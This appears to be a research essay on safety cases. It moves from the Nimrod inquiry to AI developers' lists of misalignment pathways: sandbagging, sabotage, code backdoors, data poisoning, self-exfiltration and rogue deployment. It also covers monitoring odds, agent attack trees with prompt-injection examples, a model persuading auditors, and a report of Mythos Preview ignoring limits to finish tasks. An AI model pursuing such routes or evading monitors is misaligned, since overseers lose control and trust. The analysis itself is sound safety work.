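The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* sets out many of the factual errors. The Ministry of Defence created the authority after the inquiry to regulate military flying.

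| Subject | According to the safety case | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the compartment | A detection and suppression system | Neither existed there |
| Use of the hot-air duct | Only while starting the engines | Routinely throughout flight |
| Insulation on the ducting | Present, and keeping surfaces cooler | Gaps, bare sections and poor condition |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | Once in a million flying hours | About 30 a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |
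| Fuel from an overflow valve entering the compartment | Not identified | The most likely source of the fuel |

The first four rows concern a hazard that was on the list. A longer list wouldn't have corrected the rating of H73, because the people who judged the risk relied on safeguards that didn't exist and a leak rate that maintenance staff could have told them was wrong. If that rate applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours a year. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod at its home base had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

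In the last row, the analysts had listed the hazard, a fire in the compartment, but omitted one of the ways that fuel could get there. Crews had already seen fuel escape from that valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back.

A correct rating might have made up for this omission. A fire needed both fuel and ignition. Haddon-Cave found three viable explanations for the fuel, but had no doubt that the duct ignited it. Removing the duct as an ignition source would therefore have prevented the fire however the fuel got there, including by the route nobody had listed. The same reasoning favours safeguards that block a step common to many attack paths, provided someone checks that the safeguards are in place.

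Those involved also had a chance to reopen the question in November 2004, when the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but they generally assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

### Writing down the doubts

Safety engineers have developed ways to make an author confront such assumptions. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed one called eliminative argumentation. The author lists an argument's defeaters, the specific reasons for doubt introduced earlier, and tries to eliminate each one with evidence or further reasoning.

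Their method separates doubts about a claim, doubts about the evidence and doubts about the step between them. Take the claim that a fire in the Nimrod's compartment was improbable, supported by the low leak rate for fuel couplings. An author using this method might have written down these defeaters:

- **Rebutting** (the claim is false): fuel regularly reaches the hot duct.
- **Undermining** (the evidence is unreliable): the leak rate doesn't match the maintenance records.
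- **Undercutting** (the evidence doesn't establish the claim): even if no coupling leaks, fuel could enter from somewhere else.

The undercutting defeater would have exposed the gap in the list. The analyst can raise it by asking whether the couplings are the only source of fuel, even without knowing about the overflow valve.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues put this kind of doubt into a separate "confidence argument" beside the main safety argument. In their insulin pump example, as Graydon describes it, the main argument covers hazards such as too much insulin, too little insulin, infection and electric shock. The confidence argument covers doubts about the supporting material, such as whether a patient might have altered the pump so that the design documents no longer describe it. The reply is that there are no reports of tampering and that the pump's own checks would very probably reveal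 it. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues also want confidence that the list of hazards is complete and correct, because an omission could invalidate the safety claim.

In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows with the number of doubts, or defeaters, that the author has eliminated out of those identified. The resulting score isn't a probability. An author who has eliminated nine doubts out of ten may have left the most serious one, and may have missed an eleventh. A list of defeaters can be incomplete for the same reasons as a list of hazards.

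In Assurance 2.0, their approach to building and assessing assurance cases, Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to search for defeaters until they can defend the judgement that no remaining doubt would change the decision. They also want each step from parts to whole to include an explicit reason why the parts are enough, much like the side-claims in the template by Goemans and colleagues. This can't guarantee that the list is complete, but it requires the author to defend the claim that it is, and reviewers can challenge that claim.

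### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more basic objection in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification. She argued that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", since they argued that equipment was safe instead of examining why it might not be. He also warned that complicated GSN diagrams, some of them yards long, can give people false comfort.

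Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The inquiry recommended keeping them, but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and giving a major role to the people who operate and maintain the equipment. ONR expects authors to explain potential weaknesses openly as well as strengths. Defenders of safety cases can also point to defeaters, which give the author a reason to look for evidence against the case.

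These are good answers to Leveson if someone who doesn't want the safety case to succeed reads it. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ was supposed to provide that reader. Bias can also affect a list of routes both when its writers choose the entries and when they judge how serious each one is. To catch both, a reviewer has to look for missing entries as well as check the ratings.

The change of name from "safety case" to "risk case" didn't last, and Feakins reports that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. Clymer and colleagues have since suggested that reviewers of AI systems read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins criticises this suggestion because risk cases were supposed to replace safety cases. Feakins is right about the history, but it is a weak objection to having a second team argue that a system is unsafe.

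### How AI safety cases compare

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins) compares AI safety cases with this older tradition. Its main criticism is that AI safety cases come too late. They tend to argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Tests can support an argument based on those decisions but can't replace it. On this view, a safety case should start with the design and continue until the system goes out of use.

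That is a fair criticism of a list of routes drawn up just before deployment, when the easiest ways to close a route may no longer be available. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety documentation during training partly addresses it. The comparison with engines is limited, though, because engineers can often explain why a part will hold, while AI developers understand much less about what training has produced and so have to rely more on tests. Feakins accepts that many of the older quantitative methods may not transfer to frontier AI.

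Feakins also objects to how AI researchers choose their hazards. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins asks whether giving a model a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes that threshold, or only when the model is also scheming, and who decides. Regulations and standards help settle such questions in other industries, but frontier AI developers largely settle them for themselves. A fault that a developer considers too minor to list can still be a step towards something worse.

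Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth the trouble. Feakins discusses Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who thinks that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence about risk. Feakins recognises this as the old complaint about "paper safety", in which a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision, and replies that a proper safety case gathers such evidence throughout development. The Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to gather evidence about risk, but it failed even though the industry had regulations, an independent adviser and decades of flying experience.

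The paper ends with its own GSN argument. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and Feakins supports it by examining two "identified hazardous events": deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Feakins presents these as two examples among many. A developer that wanted to use the argument for a real model would have to add the others and explain why it ended the list where it did.

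## Which routes to harm have AI developers listed in public?

Anthropic included a list of pathways in five public documents between October 2025 and August 2026, and Google DeepMind published a threat list in July 2026. Anthropic's lists are easy to compare with one another because it kept most of the headings and used the same grades in several reports.

The earliest of the five is the pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require such a report because Opus 4 had not reached the capability level that would trigger one.

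### The nine pathways of October 2025

These are Anthropic's headings, with a short explanation of each ("R&D" is research and development):

1. **Diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant R&D.** Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model does safety research slightly badly, over and over.
2. **Targeted sabotage of safety-relevant R&D.** The model leads safety research astray with a few well-chosen actions.
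3. **Code backdoors to help future misaligned models.** The model leaves hidden weaknesses in the company's software for later models to use.
4. **Poisoning the training data of future models.** The model alters training data so that a successor acquires bad aims.
5. **Leaks that sabotage the AI developer.** The model publishes the company's confidential information.
6. **Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation.** The model escapes and keeps itself running elsewhere.
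7. **Persistent rogue internal deployment.** The model sets up a lasting rogue deployment on the company's own machines.
8. **R&D sabotage within other high-resource AI developers.** The model does similar damage at another company that can train frontier models.
9. **Decision sabotage within major governments.** The model skews the information that reaches important officials.

Some of the boundaries between routes are conventions. For example, Anthropic counts a rogue copy that runs for less than a few days as targeted sabotage of research, and one that runs longer as a persistent rogue deployment.

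Seven of the nine pathways concern Anthropic itself. Anthropic thought that government use accounted for most of the risk beyond its own use, but it covered the two outside pathways more briefly.

The table below gives Anthropic's ratings. "Propensity" is the model's tendency to attempt the harm.

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other moderate or strong factors |
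|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | High | Low | Strong | Weak | Limited dependence on AI for safety research |
| Targeted sabotage | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Code backdoors | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | Standard security defences |
| Poisoned training data | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | None |
| Leaks | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Self-exfiltration | Low | High | Moderate | Strong | Limited stakes; security of the weights; limited ability to operate alone |
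| Rogue internal deployment | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak | Limited ability to carry out complex actions on internal systems |
| Sabotage at other developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | Limits on the scale and powers of deployments |
| Sabotage of government decisions | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Limits on the scale and powers of deployments |

A grade records how much a consideration adds to Anthropic's confidence that a particular pathway is not a major risk, so the same safeguard can get different grades for different pathways. Anthropic rates the same monitoring "moderate" against targeted sabotage but "weak" against diffuse sandbagging, because deliberately bad work can look much like ordinary error.

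The grades aren't numerical, so nobody can add up the rows to get a total risk. Anthropic judged that it didn't understand the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. It described the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

### How the two ratings work

Frequency is how often the model would have to misbehave for a pathway to lead to catastrophe, and complexity is how difficult the hardest single action would be. Anthropic addresses each with a different kind of evidence.

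Opus 4 would probably have failed visibly at the complex plans, which require long and secret work. It often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it was bad at covering its tracks. In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. When Opus 4 used extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it always gave itself away by mentioning the side task. However, Anthropic wasn't confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability in these tests, and said that better prompting might noticeably improve the results.

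Anthropic's argument against the routes that require frequent harmful actions is that the model has no stable bad goals. To sandbag often enough to matter, a model would have to pursue the same aim across many separate conversations. Anthropic looked for such an aim in its alignment audit, a set of tests and investigations of the model's behaviour, and found none. It couldn't rule out that an unusual situation would trigger a single bad act, but these routes require many.

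Frequent misbehaviour also gives the developer more chances to notice. Suppose a monitor catches only 5% of bad actions, each independently of the others. A model that needs 100 bad actions would go entirely unnoticed about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), compared with 95% for a model that needs only one. Anthropic reasons that a handful of unambiguous detections could lead it to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely. However, if the monitor consistently misses a certain kind of action, a model could repeat that action without being noticed.

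Simple, one-off acts are the hardest to exclude. A leak needs neither skill nor persistence, and it is the only pathway that Anthropic rated low for both frequency and complexity. Anthropic therefore had to rely on more specific evidence, such as a small test in which Opus 4 came across apparent proof of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. The model leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run 10 times.

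That is encouraging, but 110 runs without a leak are consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.7% in such situations (at 95% confidence, assuming independent runs). A rate that high could matter for leaks, because a handful might do serious damage, though it might not matter much for a pathway that needs hundreds of bad acts. Anthropic conceded that its methods were far from able to rule out rare behaviour that fits into a single conversation.

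Anthropic called leaks the least well mitigated of the nine pathways and the most likely to cause a significant incident, but also the furthest removed from catastrophe. Leaks are on the list only because Anthropic assumes that its own success makes an AI catastrophe less likely, so anything that damages the company raises the risk. Readers who doubt that assumption have less reason to worry about leaks as a route to catastrophe. Anthropic did not rank the nine by expected harm, which depends on severity as well as likelihood.

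The table understates how much the argument depends on the model's limitations. Anthropic lists a capability limit as a separate factor only when it directly stops the model from following a pathway. More often the limit works indirectly, by making a simple monitor good enough or the alignment audit hard to fool. A more capable model can therefore weaken the grades in several columns, even if the safeguards don't change.

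### Eight pathways in February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same method to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, partly to avoid difficult judgements about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published under the company's revised safety policy, lists the same eight pathways. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those used only internally, and assesses risks from chemical and biological weapons and automated research as well as sabotage.

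Leaks were no longer on the list. The short passage on "other pathways" in the *Sabotage Risk Report* doesn't mention them or explain why Anthropic removed them. Removing them makes little difference to the estimate of catastrophic risk if Anthropic was right that leaks contribute much less than the more direct pathways. But leaks were the pathway Anthropic had felt least able to rule out, and the clearest example of a simple act that its general evidence covered poorly. A reader who saw only the February table would not know that the problem had come up.

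The frequency and complexity ratings of the other eight pathways stayed the same. Several of the mitigation grades fell:

- For self-exfiltration, monitoring went from strong to moderate. Security of the weights and the model's limited ability to support itself both went from moderate to weak.
- For government decisions, monitoring went from moderate to weak, and restrictions on how governments use the model went from strong to moderate.
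- For diffuse sandbagging, limited dependence on AI went from moderate to weak.

The last of these reflects how much work Anthropic was giving its models. In 2025, it estimated that sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed to run a particular experiment or build a safeguard. In February, it raised this figure to four times. Anthropic expected this defence to weaken further as it automated more of its safety research.

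Anthropic also widened some entries. The entries on targeted sabotage and code backdoors now included the possibility that a model would talk staff out of investigating something suspicious. The entry on self-exfiltration noted that a copied model might be easier for human thieves to steal from its new location, even if the copy accomplished nothing there. These additions don't show up in the number of pathways, which fell from nine to eight.

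### Six pathways in April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which only a small group of outside customers could use. Anthropic said it left out the pathways at other AI developers and in governments because of this limited release. The remaining six pathways all concern use within Anthropic.

Anthropic also dropped the word "sabotage" from the headings, so targeted sabotage of research became "targeted undermining". The new wording fits a change in scope. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In April, it excluded honest mistakes but included misaligned actions that raise the risk only as a side effect, whether or not the model intends harm.

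Anthropic saw Mythos Preview occasionally ignore instructions and common-sense limits to finish a task when it ran into a technical obstacle. The model was usually open about this. Anthropic's automated monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs. The company found no sign of a hidden goal behind the actions, but thought it possible, though unlikely, that an extreme case could amount to one of the listed pathways.

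The clearest effect on the list was in the entry for rogue internal deployment, where Anthropic now gave two grades for propensity. It graded the lack of any tendency to start a rogue copy only "weak", since a model might start one simply to get a job done, and the lack of any tendency to use the copy for harm "moderate". Anthropic also narrowed the entry on poisoned data by excluding cases where a successor picks up a trait just by training on Mythos Preview's ordinary outputs. It classed those cases with other accidents of training, since Mythos Preview would have done nothing wrong.

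Anthropic also dropped the column for frequency and complexity from its table, though it still discussed both in the text. The new columns were "propensity", which covers whether the model would attempt a pathway, and "monitoring and security", which covers whether the attempt would succeed.

The next table compares the grades in the three reports. In each cell, lack of propensity comes first and monitoring second.

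| Pathway | October 2025 (Opus 4) | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | April 2026 (Mythos Preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Strong / weak | Strong / weak | Moderate / weak |
| Targeted sabotage or undermining | Moderate / moderate | Moderate / moderate | Moderate / moderate |
| Code backdoors | Moderate / moderate | Moderate / moderate | Moderate / moderate |
| Poisoned training data | Strong / moderate | Strong / moderate | Moderate / weak |
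| Leaks | Moderate / weak | Not listed | Not listed |
| Self-exfiltration | Moderate / strong | Moderate / moderate | Moderate / weak |
| Rogue internal deployment | Moderate / weak | Moderate / weak | Weak (to start one) or moderate (to use it for harm) / weak |
| Sabotage at other developers | Moderate / moderate | Moderate / moderate | Left out |
| Sabotage of government decisions | Strong / moderate | Strong / weak | Left out |
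| Overall risk | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models |

Six pathways appear in all three reports, and each pathway has two grades. If the comparison uses the grade for starting a rogue copy, five of the twelve grades were lower in April than in October, and none was higher.

This happened even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and said its monitoring had improved since February. Anthropic attributes this to capability growing faster. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier models and their predecessors, so experience with previous models was a poorer guide. Mythos Preview was also better at some kinds of concealment, so clean test results were less reassuring. Anthropic concluded that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards just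 to keep the risk low.

### Eight again in August

Anthropic published its next company-wide report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, "heavily" for coding, data generation and other work. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 externally.

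The AI commentator thezvi reproduces the list in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It has the same eight pathways as in February, except that the ones at other developers and in governments now use "undermining" in place of "sabotage". Leaks are still missing. Anthropic had left out the pathways at other developers and in governments in April only because so few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, so their return doesn't necessarily mean that it changed its mind about them.

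The argument around the list changed more than the list did. In 2025, Anthropic had gone through the pathways one at a time and asked what stood in the way of each. In August it divided the risk from the eight pathways by kind of misalignment instead:

- misalignment that Anthropic already knows about
- unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of situations
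- unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context, and so might not appear in training or testing

For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk down as follows:

Expected harm = P(the misalignment occurs) × (harm expected if it occurs) × (share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

thezvi accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. The division does separate two questions that the earlier propensity grades had run together: how likely it is that a model has bad aims everywhere, and how likely it is that it has them only in some rare situation. Anthropic is more confident about the former. thezvi objects that misalignment confined to certain contexts could be just as dangerous, because the context might be one in which the model is sure that nobody is testing it, or has a great deal to gain.

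The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in February. According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims about the eight pathways would by themselves have supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

To thezvi, many of the entries seem "cartoonish" in the villainy they require, and they direct attention to deliberate harm and away from damage a model does while pursuing something else. The focus on safety research may also be too narrow, since a model that disrupted other parts of the training process could have the same effect or a worse one. Anthropic's April report partly addresses the complaint about villainy by explicitly counting harmful side effects, but most of the headings still describe deliberate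 acts.

In the August report, Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. A fault that leads to harm by another route can therefore fall outside the category, however much harm it does. thezvi worries that definitions like this will turn example threats into the only threats that matter. Feakins had a similar concern about AI developers choosing their own hazards.

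Anthropic and thezvi disagree about how harmful self-exfiltration would be. In its earlier reports, Anthropic argued that an escaped model would probably struggle to do irreversible harm, and that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it. thezvi sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be anything but "quite bad". The first argument was more convincing for Opus 4, which made recurring mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic, than it is for models that can do days of skilled work.

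### Other developers' documents

Other developers publish evidence about misaligned models in system cards and safety reports. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* considers several of these documents in light of the danger that misalignment could spread between running copies of a model while people are using it. Redwood Research credits OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card with substantial evidence about the risk of losing control of a model, for example on monitoring. It thinks Meta did notably better in its Muse Spark report, because Meta combined its evidence into an overall assessment of that risk. However, Meta did not mention the danger of spread.

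Anthropic did discuss it in April, arguing that the copies can communicate only through text that monitors or staff are likely to see, so a bad aim or a complicated plan would probably be detected before it reached hundreds of them. Redwood Research largely agrees with this analysis but calls it ad hoc and complains that the later sections of Anthropic's report ignore it. The complaint is slightly unfair, since Anthropic refers back to the analysis under targeted undermining, but the overall assessments do ignore it.

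The spread of a bad aim from one copy of a model to another is hard to fit into a list like Anthropic's because it would make several of the listed pathways more likely at once instead of adding a separate outcome. It would most affect pathways that need frequent misbehaviour. Anthropic considers those unlikely because a bad aim that appears in one conversation should not recur in thousands of others, and that reasoning fails if the aim can spread between copies.

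## Which of these routes can a tree or graph represent?

Anthropic's reports describe each pathway in prose. An attack tree or attack graph could also show the separate steps of a route and the safeguards against each step. Security researchers have recently begun to draw such diagrams for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as email, web browsers and databases.

### Attack trees for a personal assistant

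The method that Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, propose starts from the harm and works backwards. An analyst maps how data moves through the system, lists the assets worth protecting, and asks the owner how bad it would be if each one leaked, changed or became unavailable. The serious answers become impact scenarios, such as the theft of customer records, and each scenario goes at the top of its own attack tree. The analyst then builds the tree in three stages:

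1. Split the impact into objectives that must all succeed. Stealing data, for example, requires someone to take control of the agent's behaviour and also to get the data out.
2. Choose techniques for each objective from public catalogues of known attacks.
3. Find the places in this particular system where each technique could work. These are the leaves of the tree.

Each leaf gets a likelihood of low, moderate or high. An objective is as likely as its most likely leaf, and the scenario is only as likely as its least likely objective. Likelihood and impact together give a risk score from 1 to 9.

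Van hamme and colleagues tried this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They imagined a developer who runs a small booking business and lets the assistant read customers' email and query the live database. The analysis produced nine impact scenarios, and eight of them had a high impact. These are the scores for the three that the paper works through in detail:

| Scenario | Source of the threat | Risk by default | Added safeguard | Risk afterwards |
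|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | Malicious customer | Very high (9) | Cut off the agent's commands from the network | Very high (9) |
| Theft of customer records | Malicious customer | Very high (9) | Also restrict outgoing email and messages | Moderate (3) |
| Overloaded database | Competitor | Very high (9) | Limit expensive queries | Moderate (3) |
| Corrupted booking records | Accident | High (6) | Make database access read-only | Moderate (3) |

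Network isolation alone didn't lower the risk of theft, because the assistant could still send data out through its messaging tools, which ran outside the isolated network. The chance of a customer manipulating the assistant stayed high throughout, because it had to read customers' email. The risk score fell only when every way of getting the data out became difficult.

The ratings are expert judgements on a coarse scale, so the scores are more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating how often an attack would succeed. Van hamme and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule for combining ratings may understate the risk when several moderate paths interact.

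### Attack graphs for teams of agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) covers applications that divide work among several agents. It extends MulVAL, the tool that derives attack graphs for computer networks from facts and rules. The new facts record which agents take requests from users, which agents pass information to each other, what tools and language model each agent uses, and which safeguards are missing. The new rules describe how a weakness in one agent exposes the next. No standard database of language model flaws existed, so *ATAG* introduced one, with 44 records covering 37 model versions.

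One of the two applications tested was a trip planner with three agents in a row. An attacker slipped an instruction into the traveller's request, the second agent followed it to a hostile website, and the third put a dangerous location into the itinerary. The other application answered email, using a coordinating agent and four specialists. An attacker sent one message to find out how the system worked, then a second that got it to reply with details of private emails.

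Gandhi and colleagues report that their graphs captured all the attacks they demonstrated, but they had written one set of rules for the misinformation attack and another for the data leak. The result is useful because it shows that a graph can express such attacks, but it doesn't show that the tool would have found them if nobody had thought of them first.

ATAG multiplies risk scores along a path, using published success rates for attacks on language models. Multiplying them treats the steps as independent, but every agent in both applications ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so a trick that works on one agent may well work on the next.

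### Whose attack is it?

Neither the OpenClaw study nor ATAG's two cases include an agent with harmful aims of its own. The OpenClaw study considers four sources of harm: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident. The assistant is either tricked or makes a mistake, such as cancelling paid bookings along with unpaid ones. In both ATAG cases, the attacker is an outsider who feeds instructions to the agents.

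A similar assumption underlies the catalogues behind these diagrams. Both methods draw on MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of threats to AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation. One of its entries describes an adversary trying to gain access to an AI model, but a misaligned model has no need to gain access to itself.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that lists organised by type of attack misclassify alignment failures because these failures involve no external adversary. It calls such a failure an "agentic insider threat". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) also compares misaligned AI to employees who misuse access their organisation gave them.

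This difference changes what a tree would have to show. In MATRA, an outsider has to take control of the agent before using it to do harm. If the agent already has harmful aims, that step is complete from the start, and the risk depends entirely on what the agent can do. Some of the safeguards would still work. Read-only access prevents the agent from changing a database, whether it would do so by mistake, on a customer's instructions or for its own reasons. But a filter that removes hidden instructions from incoming email helps only against outsiders.

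An older fault tree, from Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), does treat the AI itself as the danger, in this case an AI far more intelligent than humans. Catastrophe requires the AI to gain a decisive advantage over humanity and to act unsafely. Below these two events are six conditions, including a failure of containment, all of which must hold. The tree has no probabilities, and it concerns a hypothetical future system rather than a model in use inside a company.

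Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, modelled a case much closer to current practice. They started from the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by agents taking part in a hacking evaluation. In their model, an incident requires an agent to take a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escape its test environment, obtain usable access, keep it for long enough and avoid detection. With weak controls, 2.5% of simulated runs ended in an incident, compared with 1.9% with strong network isolation alone, 1.1% with strong monitoring alone and 0.3% with strong controls of every kind.

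All the inputs are assumptions, so only the comparison is very informative. The model includes one shared cause, since a more capable agent is more likely to get through four of the five stages. But it represents only one chain of events, and its agent pursues a better score with no hostile aim.

No public attack tree or attack graph was found in which the adversary is a model deployed inside its developer, which would be the direct counterpart of Anthropic's lists. Developers may have drawn some and kept them private, since a detailed map of a company's weak points would also help human intruders. Google DeepMind's threat list assumes this kind of adversary, but according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), it is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how human attackers behave, and a catalogue lists moves without linking them into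 paths.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, says that existing frameworks for cyber threats don't account for AI systems as autonomous threat actors. It also reports no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

### Routes that cross a boundary

Escalation of access and self-exfiltration should be the easiest routes to represent. A model that gains new permissions exceeds limits set in a configuration file, and a model that copies its weights elsewhere has to get data past the network's limits. MulVAL already takes facts about such limits as input. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) represents users, agents, tools and databases as nodes in a graph, and the information that passes between them as edges. The graph is part of a system for stopping agents from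 exceeding their permissions.

For these routes, a cut, which closes every path at once, would be meaningful evidence. If model weights can leave a network only through a few channels, a reviewer can check just those. But the graph would cover only the escape. Whether the escaped copy could keep itself running depends on the world outside the company.

Graphs designed with human intruders in mind may fit a model less well. Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDM AI Control Roadmap* that some copies of a widely used model may already have the access that a human insider would first have to obtain. A graph that follows one account from step to step could miss an attack spread across several copies.

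*Signals in the Noise* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether an AI acting autonomously would follow the "cyber kill chain", a standard description of an attack as a fixed series of phases. Attack graphs are more flexible because they don't fix the order of the steps.

A graph can represent code backdoors and poisoned training data only in part. It can show which agents are able to change a piece of code or a dataset and which systems will use it later, but not whether a particular change is harmful. Treating every permitted change as an attack step would put most of the company's ordinary work in the graph, while treating none as attack steps would leave these routes out.

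### Harm that adds up

In diffuse sandbagging, a model does safety research slightly badly over and over. It uses only the permissions it has for its job, so it crosses no boundary, and each poor result could be an honest mistake. An analyst could add a leaf called "do the research badly" to a tree, but that leaf would only restate the goal.

Suppose that serious harm follows if a model does at least 100 out of 1,000 research tasks badly. Any of the more than 10¹³⁹ different sets of 100 tasks would be enough. No particular task is essential, so preventing sabotage of even fifty tasks leaves the model 950 others. To rule out the harm, the developer would have to make sure that the model did at least 901 tasks properly. By contrast, blocking three options in the earlier example closed all 59,049 of the attacker's possible paths.

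In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) met the same problem when they studied how a developer could gradually lose control of AI agents that write its code. They decided against fault trees and similar diagrams, partly because these assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They add that no established framework breaks such pathways into quantifiable steps.

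Carlucci and colleagues instead used methods that examine how people, software and procedures affect one another. They reconstructed a typical developer's safeguards from public documents and found that code review checks individual changes but not their combined effect. An attack graph can also miss combined effects. The graph in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* is reset after each round of work, which is reasonable for checking permissions but means that it never shows a pattern spread over many rounds. However, Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts using their methods would produce different lists of hazards.

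For harm of this kind, it is useful to know how much bad work it takes to cause the harm, how much of that work someone would notice, and how often the model would attempt it. Anthropic's frequency ratings address these questions more directly than a tree could.

### Persuading people

A model might also get past a safeguard by persuasion, for example by convincing a member of staff that a suspicious result is harmless. Attack trees can include people, and Schneier's tree for opening a safe has leaves for threats and bribes. But it is hard to give such a leaf a value. A program can read a permission from a file, but whether a reviewer will believe a misleading explanation depends on the reviewer, the explanation and how busy the reviewer is that day.

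*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines this kind of failure in a hypothetical AI company whose research agent might not be trustworthy. In STPA, a safety engineering method, analysts take each instruction in a system and consider what would happen if someone failed to give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or kept it in force for the wrong length of time. In one scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve work that the auditor would otherwise have considered highly suspicious. Mylius attributes this to the agent having a way to reach the auditor and the auditor being open to persuasion.

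A graph could easily represent the agent's access to the auditor, and removing that access would block the route. But an auditor has to look at the agent's work to judge it, so the agent will usually still have some opportunity to mislead. How much that matters depends on the auditor's judgement, which a graph can include only as a rough estimate at best.

People can also defeat a safeguard without the model persuading them. In another of Mylius's scenarios, a security team detects an attempt to steal data but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish important research. An attack graph built from the company's written procedures would show the shutdown as a working defence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case for a misaligned AI with British guidance on human insiders, and similarly notes that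 harm can come from people and AI acting together, knowingly or not, and that the effects of using AI among people are hard to assure in advance.

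## What does the list prove in a developer's safety argument, and who checks it?

No program can prove that Anthropic's list of pathways is complete, so the company has to argue that low risk on the listed pathways means low risk overall. It published this argument in two quite different forms, in October 2025 and August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed both.

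### Nine pathways as a sample

In its pilot report on Opus 4, Anthropic considered its nine pathways representative enough that the evidence it had gathered would also largely address any other pathway with a severe risk. It didn't try to show that the nine were the only ones.

Much of that evidence was three general claims about the model's abilities and aims, none of which is about a pathway. If a model can't carry out any long, secret plan, that includes plans nobody has thought of.

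But each claim applies to some unlisted routes and not to others:

| General claim about Opus 4 | Unlisted routes it makes less likely | Unlisted routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable at complex tasks | Those that need a long series of correct actions | Those that need one easy action |
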